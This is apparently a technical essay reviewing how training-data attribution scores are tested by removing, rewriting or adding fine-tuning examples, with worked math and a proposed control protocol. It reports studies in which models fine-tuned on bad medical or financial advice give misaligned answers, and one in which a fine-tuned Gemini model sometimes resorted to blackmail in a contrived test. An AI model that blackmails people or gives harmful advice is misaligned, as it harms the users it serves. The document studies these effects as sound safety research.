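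These experiments provide weaker evidence about individual influence than the career-advice experiment because half of each dataset is harmless. If a score separates the harmful half from the harmless half well, removing its top-ranked examples should reduce the trait. Training only on its top 10% or 20% should increase the trait, as Kowal and colleagues found, since nearly all of those examples would be harmful. As with Li and colleagues' wrong labels, testing more than this separation would require comparing the top-ranked examples with random examples from the harmful half.

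The scores are also less similar than their shared success suggests. On three of the four datasets, the correlation between Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions was only about 0.37 to 0.45. Two scores with a correlation of $\rho$ can't both have a correlation above $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the same true effects. For $\rho=0.45$, this limit is 0.85, so if the two scores are meant to measure the same thing, both could still be fairly good, but at least one must be noticeably wrong. They may instead measure different things, since Concept Influence uses the "evil" direction and ordinary influence functions use the loss on particular answers. Removing groups of examples doesn't show which explanation is right.

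The simplest score, the vector filter, did best on real data. Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on conversations written by volunteers, about 2% to 3% of which were toxic. Training on all the conversations raised the model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on the 5% that the vector filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score and an "evil" rating of 0.8. Some of the difference in ratings may come from training on less data, because the rating generally rose with the amount of data.

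### Random documents on the same topic

Removing the top-ranked examples can succeed because they share a topic with the behavior. Removing other examples on that topic would then have worked equally well. The career-advice experiment avoids this problem because all of its data is about careers, so randomly removed examples share the topic too. A pre-training corpus covers nearly every topic, so the comparison examples have to be chosen to match the topic of the top-ranked ones.

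Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, made this comparison for OLMo 3 7B. They scored about 5.7 million documents from its pre-training corpus with TrackStar, using four sets of benchmark questions as queries. They sorted the documents into 24 topics, such as literature, health and software development. For each topic and benchmark, they made the model unlearn the 200 highest-scoring documents and compared the resulting loss of accuracy with the loss from unlearning 200 random documents on the same topic. With three random seeds, this gave 72 comparisons for each benchmark.

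| Benchmark | Median extra loss from influential documents (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (everyday social situations) | 1.6 | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU, science and mathematics | 0.20 | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU, social sciences | 0.17 | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | −0.26 | −0.43 to −0.09 |

For SocialIQA, the scores reflected more than topic. The evidence is weak for science and mathematics, where one statistical test found a significant difference but another, based on averages for each topic, did not. There was no significant difference for social sciences. For ARC-Challenge, removing the influential documents lowered accuracy slightly less than removing the random ones. Without the same-topic control, a loss of accuracy on any of these benchmarks might have seemed to confirm the scores.

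This control was even more necessary because unlearning itself harms performance. In another test, Matlin and colleagues made the model unlearn random documents from the whole corpus. This hurt performance on ARC-Challenge more than unlearning documents from most individual topics did. On the other benchmarks, it hurt performance about as much as unlearning the more harmful of the ordinary topics.

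Matching documents by topic doesn't control for other similarities, such as format. The formats with the most influence on SocialIQA included customer support pages, FAQs, and question-and-answer forums. SocialIQA also consists of questions and answers, so the influential documents may have mattered partly because of their format. A stricter control would use random documents with the same topic and format as the influential ones. Matlin and colleagues had already sorted the documents by format, so their data would allow this comparison.

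Unlearning documents also has a different effect from retraining without them. The unlearning procedure raises the model's loss on the chosen documents while trying to preserve its performance on others. It normally stops when the loss on the chosen documents is as high as the loss on scrambled versions of them. A model that had never seen those documents would still predict them far better than scrambled text, because it would have learned ordinary English from the rest of the corpus. Removing 200 documents from a corpus of more than a billion before training would probably have had no measurable effect on SocialIQA performance.

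Unlearning may favor gradient-based scores for another reason. Gradient similarity estimates the effect of one gradient step, and unlearning takes such steps in reverse. Documents with high gradient similarity should therefore do more damage when unlearned, even if the model never saw them in training. Gradient similarity is a less exact estimate of the damage in the actual experiment, because unlearning takes many steps, TrackStar modifies the gradients, and the queries came from a version of the model trained to follow instructions. The ARC-Challenge results also show that high scores don't guarantee more damage. Even so, the SocialIQA result is better evidence about how the finished model responds to further updates than about what it learned from those documents in pre-training.

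## Why removal can fail even when the examples are correctly identified

Deleting the top-ranked examples and retraining can leave the behavior in place even if the scores are perfect. The data may contain far more examples of the behavior than the model needs, or the model may have had the behavior before this training began. A failed removal shows that the scores were wrong only if deleting some other set of the same size would have removed the behavior.

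### More examples than the behavior needs

Suppose 100 examples in a large training set contribute to a bad behavior, and any 20 of them are enough to produce it in full. If $k$ of the 100 remain in the data, the retrained model misbehaves at the rate

$$B(k)=\min\left(1,\tfrac{k}{20}\right).$$

Removing any one example leaves 99 and a rate of 1, so every leave-one-out effect is zero. Removing 50 or even 80 also leaves the rate at 1. Removing 90 halves it, and only removing all 100 ends the behavior. An experimenter who had a perfect list of the 100 examples but deleted only half would see no effect. Exact leave-one-out scores would not help, as with Lin and colleagues' redundant poisoned images.

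LDS on random halves of the data would not reveal the connection either. A random half contains about 50 of the 100 examples, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the chance that it contains fewer than 20 is less than one in a billion. Every retrained model would misbehave at the full rate, so the outputs would differ only by training noise, and the expected LDS would be about zero for any scores. If the tester used random tenths of the data instead, each subset would contain about 10 of the examples, and the rate would rise and fall with the number included. A score of 1 for each of the 100 examples and 0 for all others would then have an LDS close to 1. Real LDS tests usually measure a loss or a margin, which can keep changing after the rate has reached its maximum, so they should be more likely to detect the connection.

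In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) fine-tuned a language model on equal amounts of bad medical advice and ordinary chat, then deleted 20 random groups of 685 rows, one group at a time, and measured how much less likely each retrained model was to give certain misaligned answers. Even the true labels, which mark every bad row correctly, had a rank correlation of only 0.04 with these changes. Each random group contained about 342 of the mixture's 6,849 bad rows, give or take 13, so the retrained models saw almost the same amount of bad advice. Retraining with a new random seed also reproduced the differences between groups only moderately well. The attribution methods failed on these groups too, but this is weak evidence against them because the correct labels also failed.

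Redundancy can also make the responsible examples harder to find. On CATT, the recall of TRAK and EK-FAC fell as redundancy increased. Recall fell less when Yu and colleagues instead increased the number of facts and kept the number of documents per fact constant.

### Seven behaviors of OLMo 3

In a 2026 post titled *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested removal on behaviors that nobody had planted. They started with OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on about 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the data its developers had used to turn it into a reasoning assistant.

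They chose seven behaviors that became more common with fine-tuning:

- using bold text and other formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- citing ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism
- leaning toward liberal positions
- leaning toward positions of the Chinese Communist Party
- telling users that their feelings are valid
- refusing possibly harmful requests and redirecting the user

For each behavior, Rosser and Lee scored every document with four kinds of method. The gradient method was EK-FAC. The probe was a logistic regression on the model's activations, trained to separate synthetic answers that showed the behavior from answers that did not. The activation method compared how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on a document with how it had shifted them on queries that bring out the behavior. The fourth method used a language-model judge to rate each document.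 They then removed the highest-scoring 10% or 25% of documents, retrained the model, and asked it 100 questions about the behavior.

For every behavior except refusal, the targeted removals generally did no better than removing the same number of random documents. The probe seemed to work for ethical frameworks, but that retrained model had barely learned to act as an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on the other behaviors too.

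It is especially surprising that the retrained models told users their feelings were valid as often as before. Only about 50 of the documents (roughly 0.2%) combine the word "valid" with a word like "feeling" or "concern", and each 10% removal deleted about 2,500 documents.

For the both-sides behavior, Rosser and Lee also removed documents in steps, following the judge's ranking. The behavior became rarer, but it declined just as much when they removed random documents. The amount of fine-tuning data apparently mattered more than which documents it contained.

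Correct scores would produce this pattern if all documents had about the same effect. For example, each document might make the model act a little more like an assistant, and this kind of assistant might tend to present both sides. The true scores would then be almost equal, and removing the top 2,500 documents would have about the same effect as removing any other 2,500. But useless scores would produce the same pattern, so the comparison with random removal can't distinguish correct scores from useless ones. Comparing the size of the change with the influence function's prediction would be more informative. If the function had predicted a large drop in the behavior surrogate and the surrogate hardly moved, that would be evidence against its scores.

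### Elicited or taught

Rosser and Lee suspect that fine-tuning mostly elicited these behaviors rather than taught them. OLMo 3's mid-training covers 100 billion tokens and focuses on math, code, instruction following and reasoning traces. It includes the instruction data from Tülu 3, some of which also appears in the fine-tuning data. The model may therefore have already learned to play assistants with certain habits, and fine-tuning may only have made it take on that role more reliably.

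As evidence, they fine-tuned the mid-trained model on coding problems alone. Six of the seven behaviors still became more common, although bold formatting and the validation of feelings were less pronounced than after training on the full sample. Fine-tuning on science and reasoning problems alone had similar results. If programming exercises are enough to bring out a liberal lean, it would be hard to find the documents responsible for it.

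Refusal was again the exception and did not increase at all. When Rosser and Lee added the 25% of documents that the judge or the probe had ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, refusal returned. The removal and addition results both indicate that a limited set of documents has a large effect on refusal.

They also checked how much of each behavior was present before fine-tuning. The mid-trained model often strays from the question, and only 14.5% of its responses counted as usable answers from an assistant. When they started its reasoning with "Okay," or considered only the usable answers, its behavior moved closer to the fine-tuned model's in all seven cases. This closed the whole gap for some behaviors, but considerable gaps remained for bold formatting, refusal and validation of feelings.

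In another test, they took responses from the developers' fully fine-tuned OLMo 3, cut them off just before a behavior appeared, and had the mid-trained model continue them. They concluded that most of the behaviors were already present after mid-training, but that fine-tuning had taught refusal and the validation of feelings.

This account doesn't fully explain the validation of feelings. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it, but removing a quarter of the documents did not eliminate it. Rosser and Lee repeated two of the removal experiments with a model that had not gone through mid-training, which they had to fine-tune for four times as long. Filtering worked better with this model, especially for the validation of feelings at 10%. This suggests that mid-training provides some of the redundancy, though the improvement was modest.

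Fine-tuning may instead teach the behaviors through weak signals spread over all the data. This would explain the failed removals and the coding result as well as elicitation does. But tests on the mid-trained model favor elicitation for most of the behaviors, because that model showed them without having been trained on the fine-tuning data.

In their most direct test, Rosser and Lee stripped every bold marker from the training data, rather than deleting documents, and retrained. The model used bold in just as many answers as before. A commenter on their post described a quick attempt to replicate this with Claude's help, in which stripping bold from the right documents helped but stripping it from coding documents alone did not. The commenter believed that Rosser and Lee had stripped only the coding documents, although their post describes stripping the training data in general.

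The reader also found that the mid-trained model already used bold 69% of the time when prompted in a chat format, whereas Rosser and Lee had reported 29% before fine-tuning and 96% after. The reader warned that the replication might be subtly wrong. If both findings hold up, the documents do teach some bolding, but fine-tuning accounts for much less of it than the original 67-point gap suggests.

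The setup also limits what the experiments can show about OLMo 3 itself. Only 49% of the fine-tuned model's responses counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 98% for the version its developers released. Some of the measured change in behavior may therefore come from the model still learning to stay on task.

Another commenter called the post's title mildly misleading, and a reply from the authors' side agreed that the work has no bearing on pre-training. Filtering pre-training data has worked. Researchers at Anthropic removed harmful information with a classifier and trained models from scratch on the rest, which reduced the models' harmful knowledge without otherwise degrading their capabilities. This is consistent with the distinction between eliciting and teaching, because later training can't elicit knowledge that the model never acquired.

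### A positive control

Rosser and Lee also tested their methods on a behavior with a known source. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 harmless chat examples. For each method, they removed the 6,000 highest-ranked examples and fine-tuned the model on the rest.

| Removal | Bad examples removed | Share of all bad examples | Misaligned answers |
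|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0% | 18.72% |
| Random | 3,019 | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Language-model judge | 5,837 | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| True source labels | 6,000 | 100% | 0.00% |

The activation method found 191 fewer bad examples than EK-FAC, but the model retrained after its removals was misaligned only half as often. Each rate comes from about 800 answers, so the six-point difference has a sampling error of about 1.4 points and is unlikely to be due to chance in the sampling of answers. However, Rosser and Lee give only one rate per method, and a second training run might have shown a smaller gap.

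If the gap is real, the bad examples must differ in how much harm they do, or the harmless examples must differ in how much they offset that harm. In that case, the activation method chose a more effective set to remove, even though it was slightly worse at telling bad examples from harmless ones. EK-FAC, the only one of these methods derived from an estimate of the effect of changing the data, would have ranked higher if the methods had been judged by how many bad examples they found.

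EK-FAC's advantage over random removal was only 1.8 points, about the size of the sampling error. In this case, the failure does count against the scores, because removing 6,000 examples chosen using the true labels or the judge can eliminate the behavior.

The control doesn't show that the same methods should have worked on the seven behaviors. In the control, Rosser and Lee removed half of the data, enough to take out the entire source, but in the main experiment they removed only a tenth or a quarter. Even a perfect method that removed 10% of the financial mixture would have left 4,800 of the 6,000 bad examples, and Epifano's results suggest that removing the other 1,200 would have made little difference.

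### Deleting and correcting the same rows

Epifano avoided having to find bad examples by using data with known labels. In the main experiment, Epifano fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on 6,849 rows of bad medical advice and the same number of rows of ordinary chat. Epifano chose 10%, 25% or 50% of the bad rows at random and either deleted them or had a language model replace each bad answer with a correct one. Both treatments used the same rows and the same number of training steps, with three training runs for each condition. The table shows the share of coherent answers that were misaligned, which was 28.5% when the data was unchanged.

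| Bad rows treated | After deletion | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad rows lowered the rate by only about two points. Rewriting the same rows instead cut the rate in half, so the choice of rows can't explain the difference.

Part of the difference might come from the share of bad rows left in the data. Deleting half of the bad rows leaves a dataset that is one-third bad, while rewriting them leaves one that is one-quarter bad. But rewriting only 25% of the bad rows leaves 37.5% of the data bad, and the resulting model was still misaligned less often (19.5%) than the one trained after half of the bad rows were deleted (26.3%). The corrected answers must therefore have reduced misalignment in some way other than by lowering the share of bad rows.

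If the effects of individual rows add up, replacing a bad row $z$ with a corrected row $z'$ has the effect

$$\Delta_{\text{rewrite}} = \Delta_{\text{delete}}(z)+\Delta_{\text{add}}(z').$$

Rewriting 25% of the rows lowered the rate by 9.0 points, while deleting them lowered it by 1.7, so the new answers account for the other 7.3 points. An attribution score for $z$ estimates only the effect of deleting $z$. It can't include the effect of $z'$, which doesn't exist yet when the score is computed. A method that scored every row correctly would have predicted a small effect from deletion, so the weak result of deletion isn't evidence against the method. The stronger result of rewriting wouldn't be evidence for it either, since most of that result came from the new answers, which the scores don't cover.

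The content of the new answers seems to matter. When Epifano paraphrased 10% of the bad rows but kept the bad advice, the rate was 29.6%, about the same as without any change. Correct answers to other questions also helped. Deleting a quarter of the bad rows and adding an equal number of correct answers to new medical questions gave a rate of 23.1%, roughly halfway between the rates for deletion and rewriting. Adding careful answers about subjects such as bicycles and pets, without deleting anything, gave 22.7%, which is lower than the rate after deleting half of the bad advice.

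The choice of rows had a smaller effect. Rewriting the quarter of the bad rows that a language-model judge rated most harmful lowered the rate by 3.5 points more than rewriting a random quarter. In a similar experiment with financial advice, the choice of rows made no measurable difference, while rewriting beat deletion by 14.9 points. Rewriting also beat deletion by 5.1 points on a second model, Gemma 4 12B. With only three runs per condition, some of the smaller effects are uncertain. The 95% interval for deleting a quarter of the medical rows runs from a drop of 5.4 points to a rise of 2.0. Epifano's medical experiments also train only a very small adapter in one layer, and results might differ with full fine-tuning.

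*Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail?* (2026), from Google DeepMind, reports the same contrast for traits that nobody had planted. The researchers used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to train the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts with answers by a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The resulting model often doubted that the year was 2026 and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. Both traits largely disappeared when the researchers instead used the same prompts with answers that other models had written for OLMo's fine-tuning.

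For 734 of the prompts, at least one of the two answers mentioned a date. Replacing Gemini's answers to these prompts with OLMo's removed the confusion about dates, but dropping the prompts had almost no effect. The same was true of blackmail and the 540 prompts with role-playing answers. The researchers think that when the examples are dropped, related behavior "leaks in" from the remaining answers. They say attribution is well suited to behaviors that need a few particular data points, but not to those that any large enough subset can cause.

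A small change to the made-up example produces this result. Suppose each corrected example cancels one bad example, so the rate depends on $k-c$ instead of $k$, where $c$ is the number of corrected examples. Deleting 50 of the 100 bad examples leaves 50, more than twice as many as the behavior needs, but rewriting the same 50 gives $k-c=50-50=0$, which eliminates the behavior.

Attribution scores might still help to choose which examples to rewrite. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested this on four models with one to seven billion parameters. They studied abstention, where a model declines to answer questions that have no reliable answer. They ranked fine-tuning examples with EK-FAC and selected 2.5% of the data from each end of the ranking. They deleted these examples, doubled their weight, or replaced their answers, then retrained from the same starting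 point with the data in the same order.

Deleting or doubling the examples had unstable effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction, and other weights produced no consistent pattern either. But replacing the examples' answers with abstentions made all four models abstain more, and replacing them with direct answers made the models abstain less. Both effects were larger than when Luo and colleagues rewrote random examples, so the ranking contained useful information that deletion had not revealed.

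That information need not be a correct prediction of influence. Examples from both ends of the ranking were effective targets for rewriting, even though the scores predict opposite effects for their original answers. The method may have succeeded by finding questions relevant to abstention, whatever the sign of their scores. One high-ranking example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and a new answer to that question would plausibly affect how the model answers other unanswerable ones. Luo and colleagues report that influence scores selected better examples for rewriting than the alternatives they tried, so general relevance may not be the full explanation. Redundancy can't fully explain why deletion and doubling failed here, because it accounts for changes that have no effect but not for changes that have the opposite effect from the one predicted. Those opposite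 effects suggest either training noise or wrong scores.

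## Circular validation and the controls that expose it

Correct attribution scores can fail a removal test, and a test whose design favors the scores can let incorrect ones pass. In circular validation, information or assumptions used to compute the scores also partly determine the test's outcome. This can happen in honest and careful experiments, and whether a test is circular often depends on the claim it is meant to support.

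### The same questions in the query and the evaluation

In the career-advice experiment, the experimenters built the attribution query from answers to 44 questions and then measured misalignment on the same questions. Their claim is about emergent misalignment in general, but the scores might have depended on something peculiar to these questions. Reusing the questions would not be circular if they claimed only that certain training examples affect the answers to them.

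*The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* reports two checks. In one, the experimenters computed scores from 22, 36 or all 44 questions, divided each resulting ranking of the training data into tenths, and trained models on each tenth. The relation between rank and misalignment was very similar in all three cases. However, they always evaluated the models on all 44 questions, so even when the scores came from only 22, half of the evaluation questions had helped produce them.

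The check is still informative. Suppose the scores worked only for questions in the query, and a query of all 44 gave a gap of 40 points between the top and bottom tenths. With only 22 questions in the query, the gap would be 40 points on those and zero on the other 22, or 20 points overall. The experimenters would probably have noticed that drop. They could easily have missed a smaller one, since a gap of 30 points on the unused questions would still give 35 overall. Reporting the unused questions separately would show whether the gap was smaller on them, without any further training.

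In the other check, they built queries from one type of question at a time: the model's persona and worldview, everyday interpersonal advice, or safety. Rankings from one type also predicted misalignment on the other two, only slightly less well than on its own type. This is a real held-out test and a fairly demanding one, because asking a model to design a religion has little in common with asking it about a child who may have swallowed a battery.

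### A row locator that failed on new groups

Training subsets can cause the same problem as questions. Before the rewriting experiments, Epifano tried to use attribution to find the bad medical rows. The query consisted of 71 misaligned answers, 67 of them to a single question about gender roles. Epifano summed each score over groups of 685 rows, much as in LDS, and computed the rank correlation between these sums and the effects of deleting the groups and retraining.

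Epifano developed the methods on ten groups, six of which were slices of an earlier gradient ranking. An influence function with strong damping scored best on these ten groups. Epifano then froze every choice and tested the scores on 20 new random groups.

| Score | 10 development groups | 20 new groups |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, damping 10 (selected) | 0.87 | −0.05 |
| Influence function, damping 0.0001 | 0.28 | −0.19 |
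| EK-FAC | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Content judge | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| True labels | 0.15 | 0.04 |

On the new groups, 95% of random scorings would fall between −0.44 and 0.44. No method reached 0.5, the threshold Epifano had set for success.

Choosing the best of many scores explains part of the drop. With ten groups, the correlation for a useless score has a standard deviation of 1/3, so the best of ten unrelated useless scores would average about 0.5. But most of the gradient-based scores did well on the development groups, so luck in choosing among them can't be the main reason. The six slices probably matter more, because groups cut from a gradient ranking differ far more in their gradient scores than random groups do, which makes them easier for a gradient-based method to rank. The 0.87 came from real retraining and may reflect a true difference between extreme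 groups, but it was poor evidence that the method could rank ordinary groups.

Even the true labels failed the test on the new groups, so Epifano also compared the methods by rewriting the rows each ranked highest. Rewriting the locator's top 685 rows gave a misalignment rate of 25.1%, compared with 25.7% for 685 random rows from the whole mixture and 22.3% for the content judge's top 685. The locator's scores did carry some information about which rows were bad, since its selection contained 526 bad rows and the random one contained 339. Computing the attribution scores took almost 12 hours on a high-end graphics processor, while the judge's ratings cost a few dollars.

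### Planted faults that match the score

Self-influence is high for outliers, and randomly flipping labels creates outliers. An experimenter who flips labels and then ranks the data by self-influence has therefore introduced the same property that the score measures.

A baseline that uses only the suspected shortcut can expose circular validation. When the test is to find flipped labels, the shortcut is training loss, which Koh and Liang included as a baseline in their spam experiment. When the test is to trace synthetic facts, the shortcut is word overlap, which was enough for BM25 to succeed in Yu and colleagues' tests. If the baseline does as well as the attribution method, the test can't distinguish them, although the attribution method may still provide information that the baseline doesn't.

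To look for that information, the tester has to make the shortcut useless. Suppose 100 documents teach a model that a made-up function called zorbit always returns 7. The tester adds 100 more that mention zorbit just as often but never give its value. Word overlap can't separate the two sets, but only the first set teaches the model the answer. When the task is to find flipped labels, the tester can compare wrongly and correctly labeled examples that have the same training loss. If the attribution score's AUC on these examples is 0.5, the score adds no information beyond the loss for finding flipped labels.

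### One judge for selection and grading

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Qwen 3 32B both rated the answers used in the query and graded the retrained models. If this judge penalized an overconfident tone whatever the content, the attribution scores would identify overconfident training examples. Removing those examples would make the model more tentative, so the judge would rate it as less misaligned even if its advice were just as bad. The attribution scores would have correctly predicted an effect of retraining, but the experimenters would have mistaken a change in tone for a reduction in misalignment.

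Qwen's ratings correlated at about 0.9 with those of GPT-4.1-mini, and removing a sentence expressing worry about harm from the judge's instructions barely changed the ratings. A large quirk in the ratings is therefore unlikely. Still, a correlation of 0.9 leaves 19% of the variance unshared, and removing the top-ranked examples lowered the misalignment rate by only five points. Having a second judge grade the retrained models' answers would be a more direct check and would require no new training.

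Epifano used a small Gemini model to pick the most harmful rows to rewrite and a different model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to grade the retrained models, with GPT-4o and a newer Gemini model as further checks. On the medical data, rewriting the picked rows helped more than rewriting random bad rows under all three graders. In a repetition with Gemma 4, the extra benefit was 2.2 points under Luna, but under GPT-4o it was too small to count by the rule Epifano had fixed in advance. The two graders' alignment ratings had a correlation of 0.95 on the experiments' answers, so even graders that agree this closely can lead to different conclusions about a small effect.

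### Settings chosen on the reported task

Most attribution methods have tunable settings, and tuning them can change what the score measures. Damping, for example, replaces $H^{-1}$ in the influence function with $(H+\lambda I)^{-1}$. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another. Without damping, the inverse gives the second direction 10,000 times the weight of the first. With $\lambda=10$, the ratio is about 11. As $\lambda$ grows further, the ranking approaches that of a plain gradient dot product, which ignores curvature.

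In their survey, Deng and colleagues warn that damping is hard to tune without a ground truth. *Taming Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Data Attribution* (2025) says that LDS takes too much compute to use for tuning in practice. Label-error detection usually takes less, but the paper says that such task-based measures give only "a partial picture" of a method's quality. If someone tunes a method on flipped labels and then reports how well it finds those same labels, the result mostly reflects the tuning. In Epifano's experiment, changing the damping from 0.0001 to 10 raised the correlation on the development groups from 0.28 to 0.87, but none of the six values tried gave a positive correlation on the new groups.

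The choice of layers has similar effects. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, divided the trained parameters of an image generator into 128 groups, computed LDS from the gradients of each group alone, and got very different results across groups. A tester who picked the best group and reported its LDS on the same queries used to pick it would overstate how good the method is.

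Li, Le and colleagues instead learn a weight for each group of parameters. They take the top examples from an existing method's ranking, treat them as if they were truly influential, and adjust the weights so that these examples stand out more. Success at this goal would be circular evidence that the attributions are correct, because it would only show that the new scores more strongly favor the examples the original method already ranked highest. The researchers acknowledge that the weights inherit some of the original method's biases.

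Their evaluation avoids the circularity by using three separate sets of data. They trained image classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, learned the weights from 1,000 others, and measured LDS on a further 1,000. For TracIn on ResNet-18, the weights raised LDS from 11.4% to 23.9%. The weights also raised the AUC for finding flipped labels from 0.54 to 0.61. They learned the weights without using retraining results or a list of flipped labels, so fitting the weights to these tests can't explain the gains.

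Behavior surrogates need the same separation, because in tests with planted errors, the best surrogate varied with the method and the kind of error. The tester can choose the surrogate using one set of planted errors and report results on another.

### Metrics that share a method's assumptions

A method can also have an advantage because it was built around the metric used to rank it. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) describes this problem for context attribution, which scores the passages in a prompt by their effect on a language model's answer. Its results concern prompts, not training data, and removing a passage from a prompt requires no retraining.

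Trinh and colleagues tested several methods, including ContextCite, which deletes random sets of passages and fits a linear model to the resulting changes in the answer's likelihood. The version of LDS for prompts tests how well summed scores predict nearly the same changes, and ContextCite had the highest LDS in all nine combinations of three models and three datasets. Another method, AttriBoT, approximates the effect of leaving out one passage. It did best in six of the nine combinations on Drop@1, which measures how far the likelihood falls when the top-ranked passage is missing. ContextCite did best in the other three, so a method doesn't always come first on the metric that matches it. Trinh and colleagues conclude that likelihood-based evaluations tend to favor methods that share their assumptions.

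They also measured whether the top-ranked passages were enough for a correct answer and whether the model failed without them. TracLLM, which never had the highest LDS, did best on this test in seven of nine settings. However, the test used cybersecurity questions, while LDS was measured on three other datasets, so the change of data may explain some of the change in ranking. Their combined metric also rewards a method if its ranking stays the same after the model has learned some of the passages' content. This is questionable because a passage matters less to a model that already knows its content, so a correct counterfactual score should fall.

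In training-data attribution, AirRep is the clearest case of a method trained to predict the kind of result that LDS measures, although Sun and colleagues tested it on held-out datasets.

### The limits of LDS as an arbiter

Retraining is a stronger test than a list of planted errors, but LDS also assumes that scores can be added up, whatever the attribution method. Park and colleagues justify this by noting that nearly all attribution methods are additive, because Data Shapley takes additivity as an axiom and influence functions get it from a first-order expansion. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) describes a case in which adding up scores loses all the information about which pairs of data groups make training succeed. Suppose there are four groups, A, A′, B and B′, and training succeeds only if the data includes at least one of A and A′ and at least one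 of B and B′. Each group then has a Shapley value of 1/4, so every pair sums to 1/2, even though AB, AB′, A′B and A′B′ succeed while AA′ and BB′ fail.

No other set of four scores would do better. The two failing pairs together contain each group once, so if the sum for AA′ is above average, the sum for BB′ is below average by the same amount. The failing pairs therefore always have the same average rank as the successful pairs, and the rank correlation is always zero. Changing the subset size doesn't help, because every single group fails and every set of three succeeds, which leaves no differences to predict. Even a researcher who knew exactly which groups could replace each other couldn't get an LDS above zero. The paper proposes predicting the result for each subset directly with a nonlinear model, which it tests on problems with 8 and 12 groups.

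Subset size also matters in less artificial cases. Random subsets with a tenth of the data can reveal effects that redundancy hides in subsets with half of it. If LDS is reported at only one subset size, a tester may think a result reflects the quality of the scores when it reflects the size chosen.

LDS also gives an advantage to scores fitted to random subsets. Park and colleagues describe the approach that is optimal for LDS: train models on many random subsets and choose the scores $\beta$ that minimize

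$$\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\Big(\sum_{z_i\in S_j}\beta_i-f(q,\theta(S_j))\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|\beta_i| .$$

The last term pushes most scores toward zero. Park and colleagues call this method an "oracle of sorts", though it may need tens or hundreds of thousands of training runs. If the test uses new subsets, a high LDS is valid evidence that the scores predict the results of training on random subsets of that size. But a random half of the data usually contains about half of every large category of examples, while removing the top-ranked examples may take out nearly all of one category. Scores that predict the effect of random removal well may therefore be poor at predicting the effect of removing the top-ranked examples.

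Attribution scores also depend on which model output is measured. Attributing loss and attributing a logit can rank the same training examples quite differently, even when approximation error is negligible. A good LDS for the loss on one bad answer therefore doesn't show that the scores predict how often a model gives bad advice.

Two tests that both involve real training can also disagree about which method is best. Li, Le and colleagues trained GPT-2 from scratch on Wikipedia text and measured both LDS and a "tail-patch" score, which is how much the probability of the query text rises after one more training step on the 128 highest-ranked examples. Before they added their weights, EK-FAC was best at predicting what models would learn from random subsets, with an LDS of 15.1% compared with 12.7% for TRAK. But TRAK was best at finding examples that helped the finished model, with a tail-patch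 rise of 7.8 points, while EK-FAC came third with 5.5.

Finally, random variation between training runs lowers LDS even for perfect scores. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore defines LDS in terms of the expected output over many runs and derives corrections for the noise. The effect is easiest to see with ordinary Pearson correlation. If true differences between subsets have variance $\sigma_F^2$, training noise has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$, and the tester averages $r$ runs per subset, then

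$$\rho_{\text{observed}}=\rho_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_F^2}{\sigma_F^2+\sigma_\varepsilon^2/r}} .$$

When Epifano retrained five of the groups with a second seed, about 58% of the variance came from the groups themselves. With one run per group, perfect scores would have an expected correlation of about $\sqrt{0.58}\approx0.76$. Noise alone doesn't explain a result of −0.05, though the 58% estimate is rough because it comes from five groups. The 0.76 ceiling is the same for all methods tested on the same retrained models, so it matters most when comparing LDS values from different experiments.

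### A protocol

A test of attribution by removal can include controls for all of these problems. The tester first uses development data to choose the damping, layers and surrogate, then freezes them. Each row of the table gives a control and the alternative explanation it can rule out.

| Control | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Remove random examples | Training on less data made the behavior rarer |
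| Remove examples with the highest loss | The scores only find examples that the model fits badly |
| Remove examples by representation similarity | Resemblance to the query is enough, and the gradients add nothing |
| Remove examples by a content classifier | Reading the examples is enough |
| Remove random examples on the same topic | The scores only find the topic |
| Evaluate on held-out queries | The scores fit particular questions |
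| Grade with a second judge | The result reflects one judge's preferences |
| Remove the bottom ranks as well as the top | The scores find relevant examples but not the direction of their effect |
| Use several removal sizes | The result depends on one convenient cutoff |
| Use several training seeds | The difference is luck |
| Compute one retraining metric, such as LDS, from the same scores | The scores only work for the groups chosen for removal |

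The career-advice experiment already includes many of these controls, but the experimenters did not report a baseline for representation similarity, or LDS.

The full protocol takes at least 255 training runs. Four rankings (attribution, loss, similarity and classifier), two ends and three sizes make 24 conditions, and the two kinds of random removal add six. With five seeds each, that is 150 runs, plus five on the full data and at least 100 for LDS. This may be practical for fine-tuning on a few thousand examples, but not for pre-training a large model.

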